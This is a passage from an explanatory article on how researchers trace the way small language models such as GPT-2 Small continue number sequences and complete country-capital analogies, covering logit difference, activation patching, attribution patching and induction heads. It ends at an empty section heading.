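# How small language models continue sequences and complete analogies, and why the prompt changes the answer

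## Language models, example prompts and the two tasks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the pieces that came next in a large body of text receive high probabilities. To produce a sentence, a program runs the model, picks a likely next piece, appends it to the text and repeats.

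A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the same model can do different tasks depending on its prompt, the text that a user gives it. A model usually continues "1 2 3" with "4". If the prompt lists a few countries with their capitals and then a country alone, the model can often supply the missing capital. Both tasks are simple enough that researchers can try to trace the computation through a small model step by step. The model can fail at either task when someone changes the examples or just their layout.

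### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Before the model runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list called the vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to look inside models, explains that the vocabulary comes from the most frequent substrings, so tokens vary a lot in length. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare word is split into several.

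For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The tutorial gives an example from GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, John and Mary go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The token "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the denominator, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits. That difference is 2.74, so the ratio should be $e^{2.74}$, or about 15.5. The published percentages give 70.07 / 4.54, or about 15.4, which agrees up to rounding.

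Adding 10 to every logit would not change any of the probabilities. A single logit is therefore not very informative by itself, which is one reason researchers use differences between logits.

### What happens between input and output

The models in question are transformers, a network design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic in the form that most of this research uses. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer $l$ performs two additions at every position:

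$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the layer's attention heads, indexed by $h$, and the second from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into the logits for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query vector at $i$ with the key vector at every position up to and including $i$, divides by a constant, and applies a softmax to get weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to sum the value vectors, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the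 result to the residual stream at $i$. The query and key vectors therefore determine which positions the head draws on, and the value vectors what it carries over. A head cannot draw on later positions, so in "1 2 3" the position of "3" can receive information from "1" and "2", but they cannot receive information from "3".

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (each of these is a neuron), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In a common interpretation, which Ferrando and colleagues take from earlier work, each neuron detects some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present.

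*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that this design makes the residual stream the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Because the final vector is a sum and the step from that vector to logits is very nearly linear, a researcher can split the logit of "4" into a contribution from each head and each MLP. The split covers only direct effects. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "4" and still matter a great deal, because later components use what it wrote.

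Each head has a label of the form layer.head, with both numbers starting at zero. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its heads run from 0.0 to 11.11, and 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer. The label gives only a head's position, so head 9.1 in another model has no special relation to head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small.

### In-context learning and the two prompts

In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. An example is a solved input-output pair, or a member of a sequence, and the query is the last, unanswered item. (The query vector inside an attention head is a different thing with an unlucky name.) Two prompts will serve throughout:

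> 1 2 3

> Poland : Warsaw, Japan : Tokyo, China :

In the number prompt, the query is the empty place after "3" and the right answer is "4". In the capitals prompt, the query is "China" and the right answer is "Beijing".

Some of this is only loosely "learning". The capitals prompt doesn't include the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, so the model must have learned it in training. The examples only show what kind of statement about China is wanted, and in what form. The form matters a lot. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters) for capitals with a question and no solved example. Only 5.6% of its outputs began with the capital. For Poland, the model produced the full sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", which is correct but counts as a failure because it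 doesn't begin with "Warsaw".

Published experiments use variants of the two prompts. Merullo and colleagues write the capitals task as questions and answers with one solved example. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, put a tab between country and capital and a line break between pairs. With that layout, Gemma-2 2B, a Google model of about 2 billion parameters, answered 80% of test queries correctly after one example, 90% after three and 88% after ten. They also tested six other models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy after ten examples ranged from 41% to 91% across those six, so size alone evidently does not determine whether a small model can do the task.

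In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) mostly use prompts that place sequence members among other words, such as a list of people born in February, March and April. They wanted to see how GPT-2 Small separates sequence members from everything else, which a bare "1 2 3" would not show.

### Scoring by logit difference

The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the right next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It was 2.74 for the John and Mary sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that made this sentence type a standard test case, reports an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over many such sentences. According to TransformerLens, the measure is useful because it ignores any constant added to all the logits and cancels out parts of the task that the two candidates share. For example, "Mary" and "John" are both names,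 so the subtraction removes whatever raises the logits of names in general.

That second property makes the choice of wrong answer part of the experiment. For "1 2 3", Lan and colleagues take the last number in the prompt and compute

$$\text{logit}(4) - \text{logit}(3)$$

A model that just repeated the last item would score below zero. If the wrong answer were "Paris" instead, any model that predicted a number would score well, even if it couldn't count. A wrong answer of "9" would be better but would still miss the most likely error, because a model could rank "3" first, "4" second and "9" far behind, and score well above zero.

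For the capitals prompt the wrong answer should be another country's capital:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Beijing}) - \text{logit}(\text{Tokyo})$$

The examples make every capital more likely, but only the query favours Beijing over Tokyo, so the difference between their logits measures whether the query has had its effect. Tokyo is the last answer in the prompt, so the difference also tests whether the model is copying that answer. Comparing Beijing with Rome would test the effect of the query with less interference from copying. Subtracting the logit of "China" would instead measure whether the model has got from the country to its capital, and Merullo and colleagues track that quantity from layer to layer.

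Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, provide a check that such a score follows the query. Their prompts run in the opposite direction and contain no solved examples: "Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania". When the correct country was scored against another, GPT-2 Small averaged 6.12 over 190 prompts, or odds of roughly 450 to 1. They then replaced each capital with the other country's, such as Tirana with Brasilia, and kept the scoring the same. The average fell to −6.72, an almost symmetric swing, because the altered prompt calls for the answer that had been wrong. Researchers use such altered prompts in activation patching, where they move internal states from one run into another.

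The logit difference can reflect a model's bias towards certain tokens as well as the content of the sentence. In GPT-2 Small, a bias in the final step raises "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence, so the tutorial runs each sentence with the names both ways round and averages the results. A positive logit difference also does not mean that the right answer was the model's top prediction. When GPT-2 Medium starts its reply with "The", "Warsaw" may still have a much higher logit than "Tokyo", so a study that counts correct answers will get a different result from one that averages logit differences. The measure suits tasks with a single right answer. When many answers are right, as when any later year will do, Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of the right answers and subtract those of the wrong ones.

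### Where tokens get in the way

GPT-2's vocabulary has different tokens for a word with a leading space and the same word without one. After "1 2 3", the token to score is therefore " 4", and looking up "4" without the space gives the wrong logit. Spaces also affect how the tokeniser splits words. Lan and colleagues put a space before every number word because, without it, the tokeniser split "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three.

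Numbers can also be split into several tokens. In the range from 500 to 600, GPT-2 Small's next token was sometimes "524" and sometimes only "5". If "523" and "524" both begin with the token "5", the right and wrong answers have the same first token, so the logit difference is zero however well the model counts. Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, splits even "10" into "1" and "0". For this reason, Lan and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 12 with GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 9 with Llama-2-7B, so the two sets of results are a little less comparable than they look.

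Capitals cause the same problem. Kuala Lumpur always takes more than one token, and Panama City begins with the query, Panama, so a correct answer and a mere repetition of the query start with the same token. The tutorial uses only single-token names and keeps all its prompts the same length so that their final positions line up. Bakalova and colleagues allow longer names, treat all the tokens of a country or capital as one unit, and let the model write until a line break before they mark the answer. The tutorial's stricter rules give cleaner measurements but cover fewer words.

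### What counts as small

"Small" has no official definition for language models, but most of the models that researchers have examined for these two tasks have at most about 3 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small is near the bottom of that range, and Gemma-2 2B is near the top. Lan and colleagues give GPT-2 Small's size as 117 million parameters, while other sources give figures from 80 to 124 million, probably because some leave out the table of token vectors.

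The main attraction of small models is that a researcher can test every component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so a researcher can disable each of the 156 in turn and see what the model can no longer do. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, so it needs more tests, and each test takes more computation. The number of connections between components grows even faster than the number of components, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small. Even on Gemma-2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, one patching run took Bakalova and colleagues about 40 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor with three examples in the prompt, and about four hours with ten.

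A drawback of small models is that the tasks have to be easy. GPT-2 Small does not seem able to continue number words beyond twenty, and Hanna and colleagues left out several tasks from earlier studies because the model could not do them.

A mechanism found in a model of one size also may not exist in a model of another, and the evidence so far is mixed. The routes between prompt positions that Bakalova and colleagues selected on Gemma-2 2B still accounted for at least 90% of performance in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions when the prompt held ten examples, but all three models belong to one family. Lan and colleagues found counterparts in Llama-2-7B for some of the heads that matter in GPT-2 Small, though Llama-2-7B, unlike GPT-2 Small, needed most of its MLPs for the task. Merullo and colleagues extracted a vector from GPT-2 Medium that raised the correct capital in the model's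 predictions for unrelated text. When they repeated the procedure on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the effect on capitals was only weakly positive. The procedure depends on choosing the right layers for each model, so this result may reflect a poor choice of layers rather than a missing mechanism.

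## Activation patching

Activation patching is an experiment that can show which of a model's internal states produced its answer. A researcher takes an internal state from a run on one prompt, inserts it into a run on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Recording every internal state while a model continues "1 2 3" with "4" would not show which of them produced the "4". Researchers also call the method causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis, though some use one of these names only for a particular variant.

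### The procedure

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual version, which runs the model three times. For example, the clean prompt could be "1 2 3", the corrupted prompt "8 1 6", and the score logit(4) − logit(3).

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component at every token position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
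3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the stored output from the clean run. All later layers then work from the altered state.

The usual way to express the result is as the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

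LD stands for the logit difference. If, for example, LD is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Negative values are possible because some components push the model away from the right answer. The values for different components don't have to add up to 1. If one head passes its result to another, patching either of them may restore the same 60%.

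The researcher then repeats the third run for every state of interest. Testing every head in GPT-2 Small at each of the three token positions in "1 2 3" takes 432 patched runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with coarser patches, such as the whole residual stream at one position after one layer. That takes only 36 runs here, and the results help the researcher choose which heads and MLPs to test.

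A sweep over the residual stream also shows where information moves. In the capitals example, the corrupted prompt ends with "Italy:" instead of "China:", and the score is logit(Beijing) − logit(Rome). The prompts differ in one token, so before the first layer the residual streams differ only at that token's position, and patching the vector there turns the corrupted run into the clean one. After the last layer, only the vector at the final position (the colon) affects the next token, so patching the country's position does nothing and patching the colon's position fully restores the clean score. In between, attention heads carry the information from the country to the colon, and a plot of recovery by layer and position shows where. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, found a similar progression in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters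 that had to predict the output of short Python programs. The patches that worked were at the altered code or comment in early layers, at a few later tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

### What the corrupted prompt decides

A patch can only have an effect if the patched state differs between the two runs, so the corrupted prompt determines which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre picks out the components that deal with the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian instead picks out those that deal with the language, and may not change how the model recalls the fact.

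The number prompt has several possible partners:

| Corrupted prompt | What it changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| 5 6 7 | the numbers, but not their order | components that carry which number comes next |
| 8 1 3 | the order, but not the last number | components that detect an ascending sequence |
| 8 1 6 | the order and the last number | both |

Lan and colleagues give "8 1 4" as an example of a corrupted "1 2 3". It would be a poor choice as the only corrupted prompt, because a model that just repeats the last number produces "4", the right answer to the clean prompt. The corrupted score could then be high for a reason unrelated to counting. If it were 3 instead of −1 (again made-up numbers), the gap to the clean score of 4 would be 1 instead of 5, and a patch that moved the logit difference by 0.5 would show a recovery of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The prompt "8 1 6" would avoid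 this problem, because repeating gives "6", counting up gives "7", and the score uses neither number. Lan and colleagues' results don't depend on this one pair, since they insert average states from a whole dataset of corrupted prompts.

The choice can change which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching could find a known set of attention heads that GPT-2 Small needs for the John and Mary sentence. Three of these heads copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and scored by logit difference, patching found only one of the three. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

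Researchers often want to go from single components to a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt while exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks. For confirming a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of changes that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

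### Swaps, random replacements and noise

A symmetric swap replaces the key token with a related one of the same length, such as China with Italy. The result is an ordinary prompt with its own correct answer. Random replacement draws new tokens either from the same category, as Lan and colleagues do with numbers, or from the whole vocabulary. A third method leaves the text unchanged and adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, which hides what those tokens were. It needs no partner prompt, which made it attractive for early work on factual recall.

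Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps and often got different results. They had GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) complete facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and restored MLP outputs five layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With swaps, the peak hardly stood out, and across settings it was two to five times lower than with noise.

The likely reason is that noise puts the model into states that never arise from real text. On clean prompts, the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name give it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap they behave the same way with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When Zhang and Nanda restored an earlier group of heads that normally steers the copying heads, recovery was 1.04 on swapped prompts but only 0.49 on noisy ones.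 They call the evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the swap produced the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that if the noise level is slightly too low, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

Swaps are not always the best choice for the number prompt, though. When "1 2 3" becomes "5 6 7", the answer changes but the model is still continuing a sequence, so the swap can't show how the model detects one. To study detection, a researcher has to break the sequence, and using random numbers does this while keeping the prompt a plain list of numbers.

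### Corruption as a tool and as a test

Researchers also corrupt prompts to test robustness, measuring how often a model still gives the right answer when its input contains mistakes. The right answer stays the same in those tests. Activation patching can use prompts that look identical, but there the corruption is supposed to change the answer. A low score for "4" on "8 1 6" is therefore not a failure, because "4" isn't the right continuation.

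Abdelsalam and colleagues use one set of prompts to measure robustness to contradictions and to find where in the model the contradictions take effect. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each with two variants in which the code contradicts a name or comment. One variant changes the code, and the other changes the name or comment. They found that the contradictions significantly reduced the number of correct predictions. They then patched residual-stream states between the consistent and contradictory versions to locate the effect.

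### Which way to patch

A researcher can also patch a corrupted state into the clean run and measure how far the score falls. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching a clean state into the corrupted run denoising. Neither method requires random noise. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it.

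Restoring a component in the corrupted run and damaging it in the clean run test different properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a later one. If the behaviour requires both, damaging A in the clean run breaks it, but restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because B is still wrong. If either is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but damaging A has no effect, because B is still intact. Both arrangements occur in real models. A later head may depend on an earlier one, and some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails.

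Denoising can leave the output unchanged even when the restored component holds relevant information, because the model may also need a second component that the researcher hasn't restored. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, an inference that fails in such cases.

A component with high recovery may be passing on an answer that other components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the whole circuit, because damaging the head, the neuron or the vector of either word breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring its output alone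 brings "Prize" back. The restored output comes from a clean run, so it already contains the result of the earlier steps.

Patching several components at once can detect those that work together. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL and got peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each MLP separately. Patching groups is less precise, however, because a peak "at layer 16" describes a group of layers around 16.

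### Logit difference, probability and rank

Both guides prefer the logit difference as the measure, though they share an author, Nanda, so their agreement isn't independent. The main argument is that a component's contribution to the residual stream shifts the logits by a roughly fixed amount, but the effect of that shift on a probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5% and a probability of 30% to 76%. Measured by probability, the same component would seem negligible in the first case and decisive in the second.

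The choice of measure can change the conclusions. Zhang and Nanda ran experiments with swapped prompts on GPT-2 XL and added up the effects of MLPs at different tokens of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The last subject token mattered 4.33 times as much as the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. The evidence that models recall facts at the last subject token is therefore weaker by logit difference.

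Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. For example, head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small works against the right name, but that name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring it lowered the probability by 0.022, which was less than the fall of about 0.027 that Zhang and Nanda required to count a head as detected. Measuring the logit difference instead revealed the head.

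Rank, the position of the right answer in the model's list of predictions, is an even cruder measure. In Heimersheim and Nanda's plots for GPT-2 Medium completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, rank jumps around layer 15 and is flat elsewhere. A score that counts only top answers doesn't change when a patch lifts "4" from tenth place to second, and it may credit the whole improvement to whichever component moves "4" into first. Such a score makes more sense for checking a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

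The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that wrecks the whole computation may bring the two logits close together and so move the difference towards zero. With the illustrative scores of 4 and −1, a difference of zero would count as a recovery of 0.2. With a symmetric swap that gives scores of 4 and −4, it would count as 0.5, although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also looking at the separate logits, to check that the right answer's logit went up.

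### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without requiring a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average output over a set of prompts. A third version replaces it with the component's output on a different input, which is the same as noising when that input is the corrupted prompt.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters most for components that add roughly the same vector on every prompt. Later layers may depend on that vector even though it has nothing to do with counting. Zero ablation removes it and can make the component look essential, whereas mean ablation leaves it nearly unchanged. The first MLP in GPT-2 is known to affect the output strongly on any task, so Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of their factual recall plots.

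The choice of prompts to average over also matters. Lan and colleagues average over corrupted sequences, so the replacement keeps the information that the prompt contains numbers or months but loses their order. Starting with the full model, they replace one component at a time, from the last layer to the first. They keep each replacement if the score stays above 80% of the original and undo it otherwise. They then sweep from the first layer to the last, and continue alternating directions until a sweep adds no new replacements.

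Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a corrupted prompt to zero or mean ablation. Ablating a head removes everything it carried, including the language of the text and the type of word due next, so the score may fall for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study. Zero and mean ablation also tend to take the model further from the states that real text produces.

### Path patching

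An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the altered output. Path patching limits the change to one connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace component A's term in the input to one later component, C, and leave that term unchanged for the others. C's changed output then passes through the rest of the model as usual.

Patching the direct path from A to C can distinguish two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, A affects C only through an intermediate component B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B strengthens or weakens the signal. The patch changes the output only in the second structure.

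*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a formal way to state claims about where in a network a behaviour takes place. In practice, researchers often work backwards. They identify the heads that matter for the output, then the heads that matter for those, and so on towards the input. *Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching in this way to find the heads behind the John and Mary sentence, and *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained on different languages, describes the same approach. Zhang and Nanda's own experiments missed some heads, which they take as evidence that patching single components is not enough to recover the full circuit.

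The drawback is the number of runs, because each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections needs its own test on every pair of prompts.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let $M$ be the score, $a$ the state in the run that receives the patch, and $a + \delta$ the state that would replace it. The true effect and its first-order approximation are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

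The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in $a$. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, produces the gradients for every component at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore yield an estimate for the whole model on one pair of prompts (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). This saves a modest amount of computation for 156 components and far more for individual neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron states to test.

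The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a + \delta$. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head gives a position an attention weight of 0.99, and the patch lowers the softmax input for that position by 10. The softmax is almost flat at 0.99, so the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by only about 0.1, but it actually falls to less than 0.01. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the softmax exactly and applying the approximation only to the computation after it.

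They also describe how the estimate can miss a component whose direct effect and effect through later layers nearly cancel. If these effects are 2.0 and −1.8, the true total is 0.2, but a 10% error that turns −1.8 into −1.98 shrinks the estimate to 0.02. To address this, they repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the response of the rest of the network. They write it as

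$$\Delta - \nabla_a M \cdot \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score and so describes how the gradient itself changes. They compute the quadratic term with an additional backward pass and add it to the estimate. For large patches they split the path from $a$ to $a + \delta$ into several steps and correct each one. The table gives their average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Pythia-410M is an open model with 410 million parameters.

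| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B, John and Mary | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

Of these tasks, factual completion is the closest to the capitals prompt, and it has by far the largest errors, most of which remain after the correction. Part of the gap may come from how Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts, since they swapped names in the John and Mary sentences but put a random token into the factual ones. Even so, attribution patching alone is weak evidence for a study of capitals.

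To guard against errors in the estimate, researchers usually rank all components by it and then test the top of the list with real patches. This removes false positives but misses components that the estimate ranked too low. In GPT-2 Small, head 4.11 ranked 7th by its true effect on the John and Mary task but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would not have tested it.

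Other 2026 work examines patterns in the errors. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the error for each component tended to be similar from prompt to prompt. A few exact measurements can therefore correct many estimates. On factual completion in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this correction cut the error in the estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients from the midpoint between the two states give estimates close to the true effect at the position where the model produces its answer. This makes mathematical sense, because the midpoint gradient is exact whenever the score is a quadratic function of the state. The paper treats this as only a partial answer to the open problem of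 when the first-order estimate is good enough.

### The logit lens, probes, attention knockout and Patchscopes

The logit lens converts the residual stream after a middle layer directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. Lan and colleagues use it to find the layer at which the top token changes from the last number in the prompt to the next number in the sequence. The lens only reads the residual stream, as *PatchLens* notes, whereas patching changes it. Seeing "4" at some layer doesn't alone prove that later layers use it. Early layers may also hold the answer in a form that the lens can't decode.

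A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on stored states. For example, it might predict from the vector at the last number whether the numbers so far were in order. The probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compares the sum with a threshold. High accuracy on new prompts means that the vector contains the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

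Attention knockout blocks the flow of information from one position to another. The researcher sets the relevant attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero, usually in several layers at a time. If blocking the final colon from attending to "China" ruins the answer when done in the middle layers but not in the late ones, the information has probably reached the colon before the late layers. The term can be confusing because Lan and colleagues use "knockout" to mean ablating whole components.

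Patchscopes move a stored vector into a different prompt that gets the model to express the vector's content in words. The second prompt might show a few words, each written twice, followed by a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's state with the vector from the "China" position and reads what the model writes next. The output is easier to interpret than a list of logits, but it depends on the wording of the second prompt. A small model may also fail to express information the vector contains.

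## Induction heads and the copying of repeated patterns

Given "A B C A", a language model will usually predict "B", because "B" came after "A" the last time. This works even if the letters stand for random tokens that never occurred together in the training text, so memorised phrases can't explain it. Induction heads are the attention heads that do this copying.

### How two heads copy a pattern

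The copying takes two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came before it. In "A B C A", it adds a record of "A" to the residual stream at "B", of "B" at "C", and of "C" at the last "A". The head in the later layer, the induction head, compares the current token with these records. The current token is "A", and only the position of "B" has a record of "A", so the head attends to that position and raises the logit of "B".

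| Head | Query vector | Key vector | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, updating the position of "B" | its own place in the text (second) | the place of the earlier token (first) | the earlier token, "A" |
| Induction head, updating the last "A" | the current token, "A" | the predecessor of the earlier token ("A", at the position of "B") | the earlier token, "B" |

An induction head's key vector at each position has to encode the preceding token. If it encoded the token at its own position, the last "A" in "A B … A" would match the first "A", and the head would copy "A" instead of "B". An earlier layer has to supply the information about the preceding token, so ordinary one-layer models don't form induction heads.

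*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head works at the last "A" instead. It attends to the first "A" and copies that token's position, 1. The induction head's query vector shifts this forward to 2, which matches the position of "B". The prediction is the same, but patching the model would reveal the crucial information at the last "A", not at "B".

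### Identifying induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). For a sequence of $s$ tokens, the usual prefix-matching score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

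where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention weight from the second occurrence of token $i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head that put all its attention there would score 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure copying. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues examined scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying.

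### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models at successive stages of training. They use "in-context learning" to mean how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, which is a broader sense than solving a task from examples. They measure this as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token.

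In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between token 50 and token 500 was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the geometric mean probability of the right token was about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there.

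The largest changes were in predictions that copying would affect. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys" when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen at the same time may still have a common cause. Perhaps this is when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. To go beyond the coincidence in timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key vector at position $j$ with the one before it:

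$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This lets a head use the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The result makes it much more likely that induction heads cause in-context learning in small models, though larger models could have additional mechanisms.

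### What the ablations showed

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning, by their measure. For small models with MLPs, they call the evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism only suggestive. They did no ablations on their full-size models.

MLPs complicate the test because they can compute something new from a head's output. Removing the head also removes the result of that computation, so the drop in score doesn't measure the head's contribution alone. In Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, *Reading Without a Reader* reports that ablating the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. This makes it hard to credit the behaviour to attention alone, but it doesn't show that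 the MLP does the copying, because ablating a whole MLP can damage a model in ways unrelated to copying.

Ablating a head in a finished model also can't show how an ability developed during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablation shows that the trained model needs the head, but that the ability could still have developed for other reasons.

### What copying cannot do

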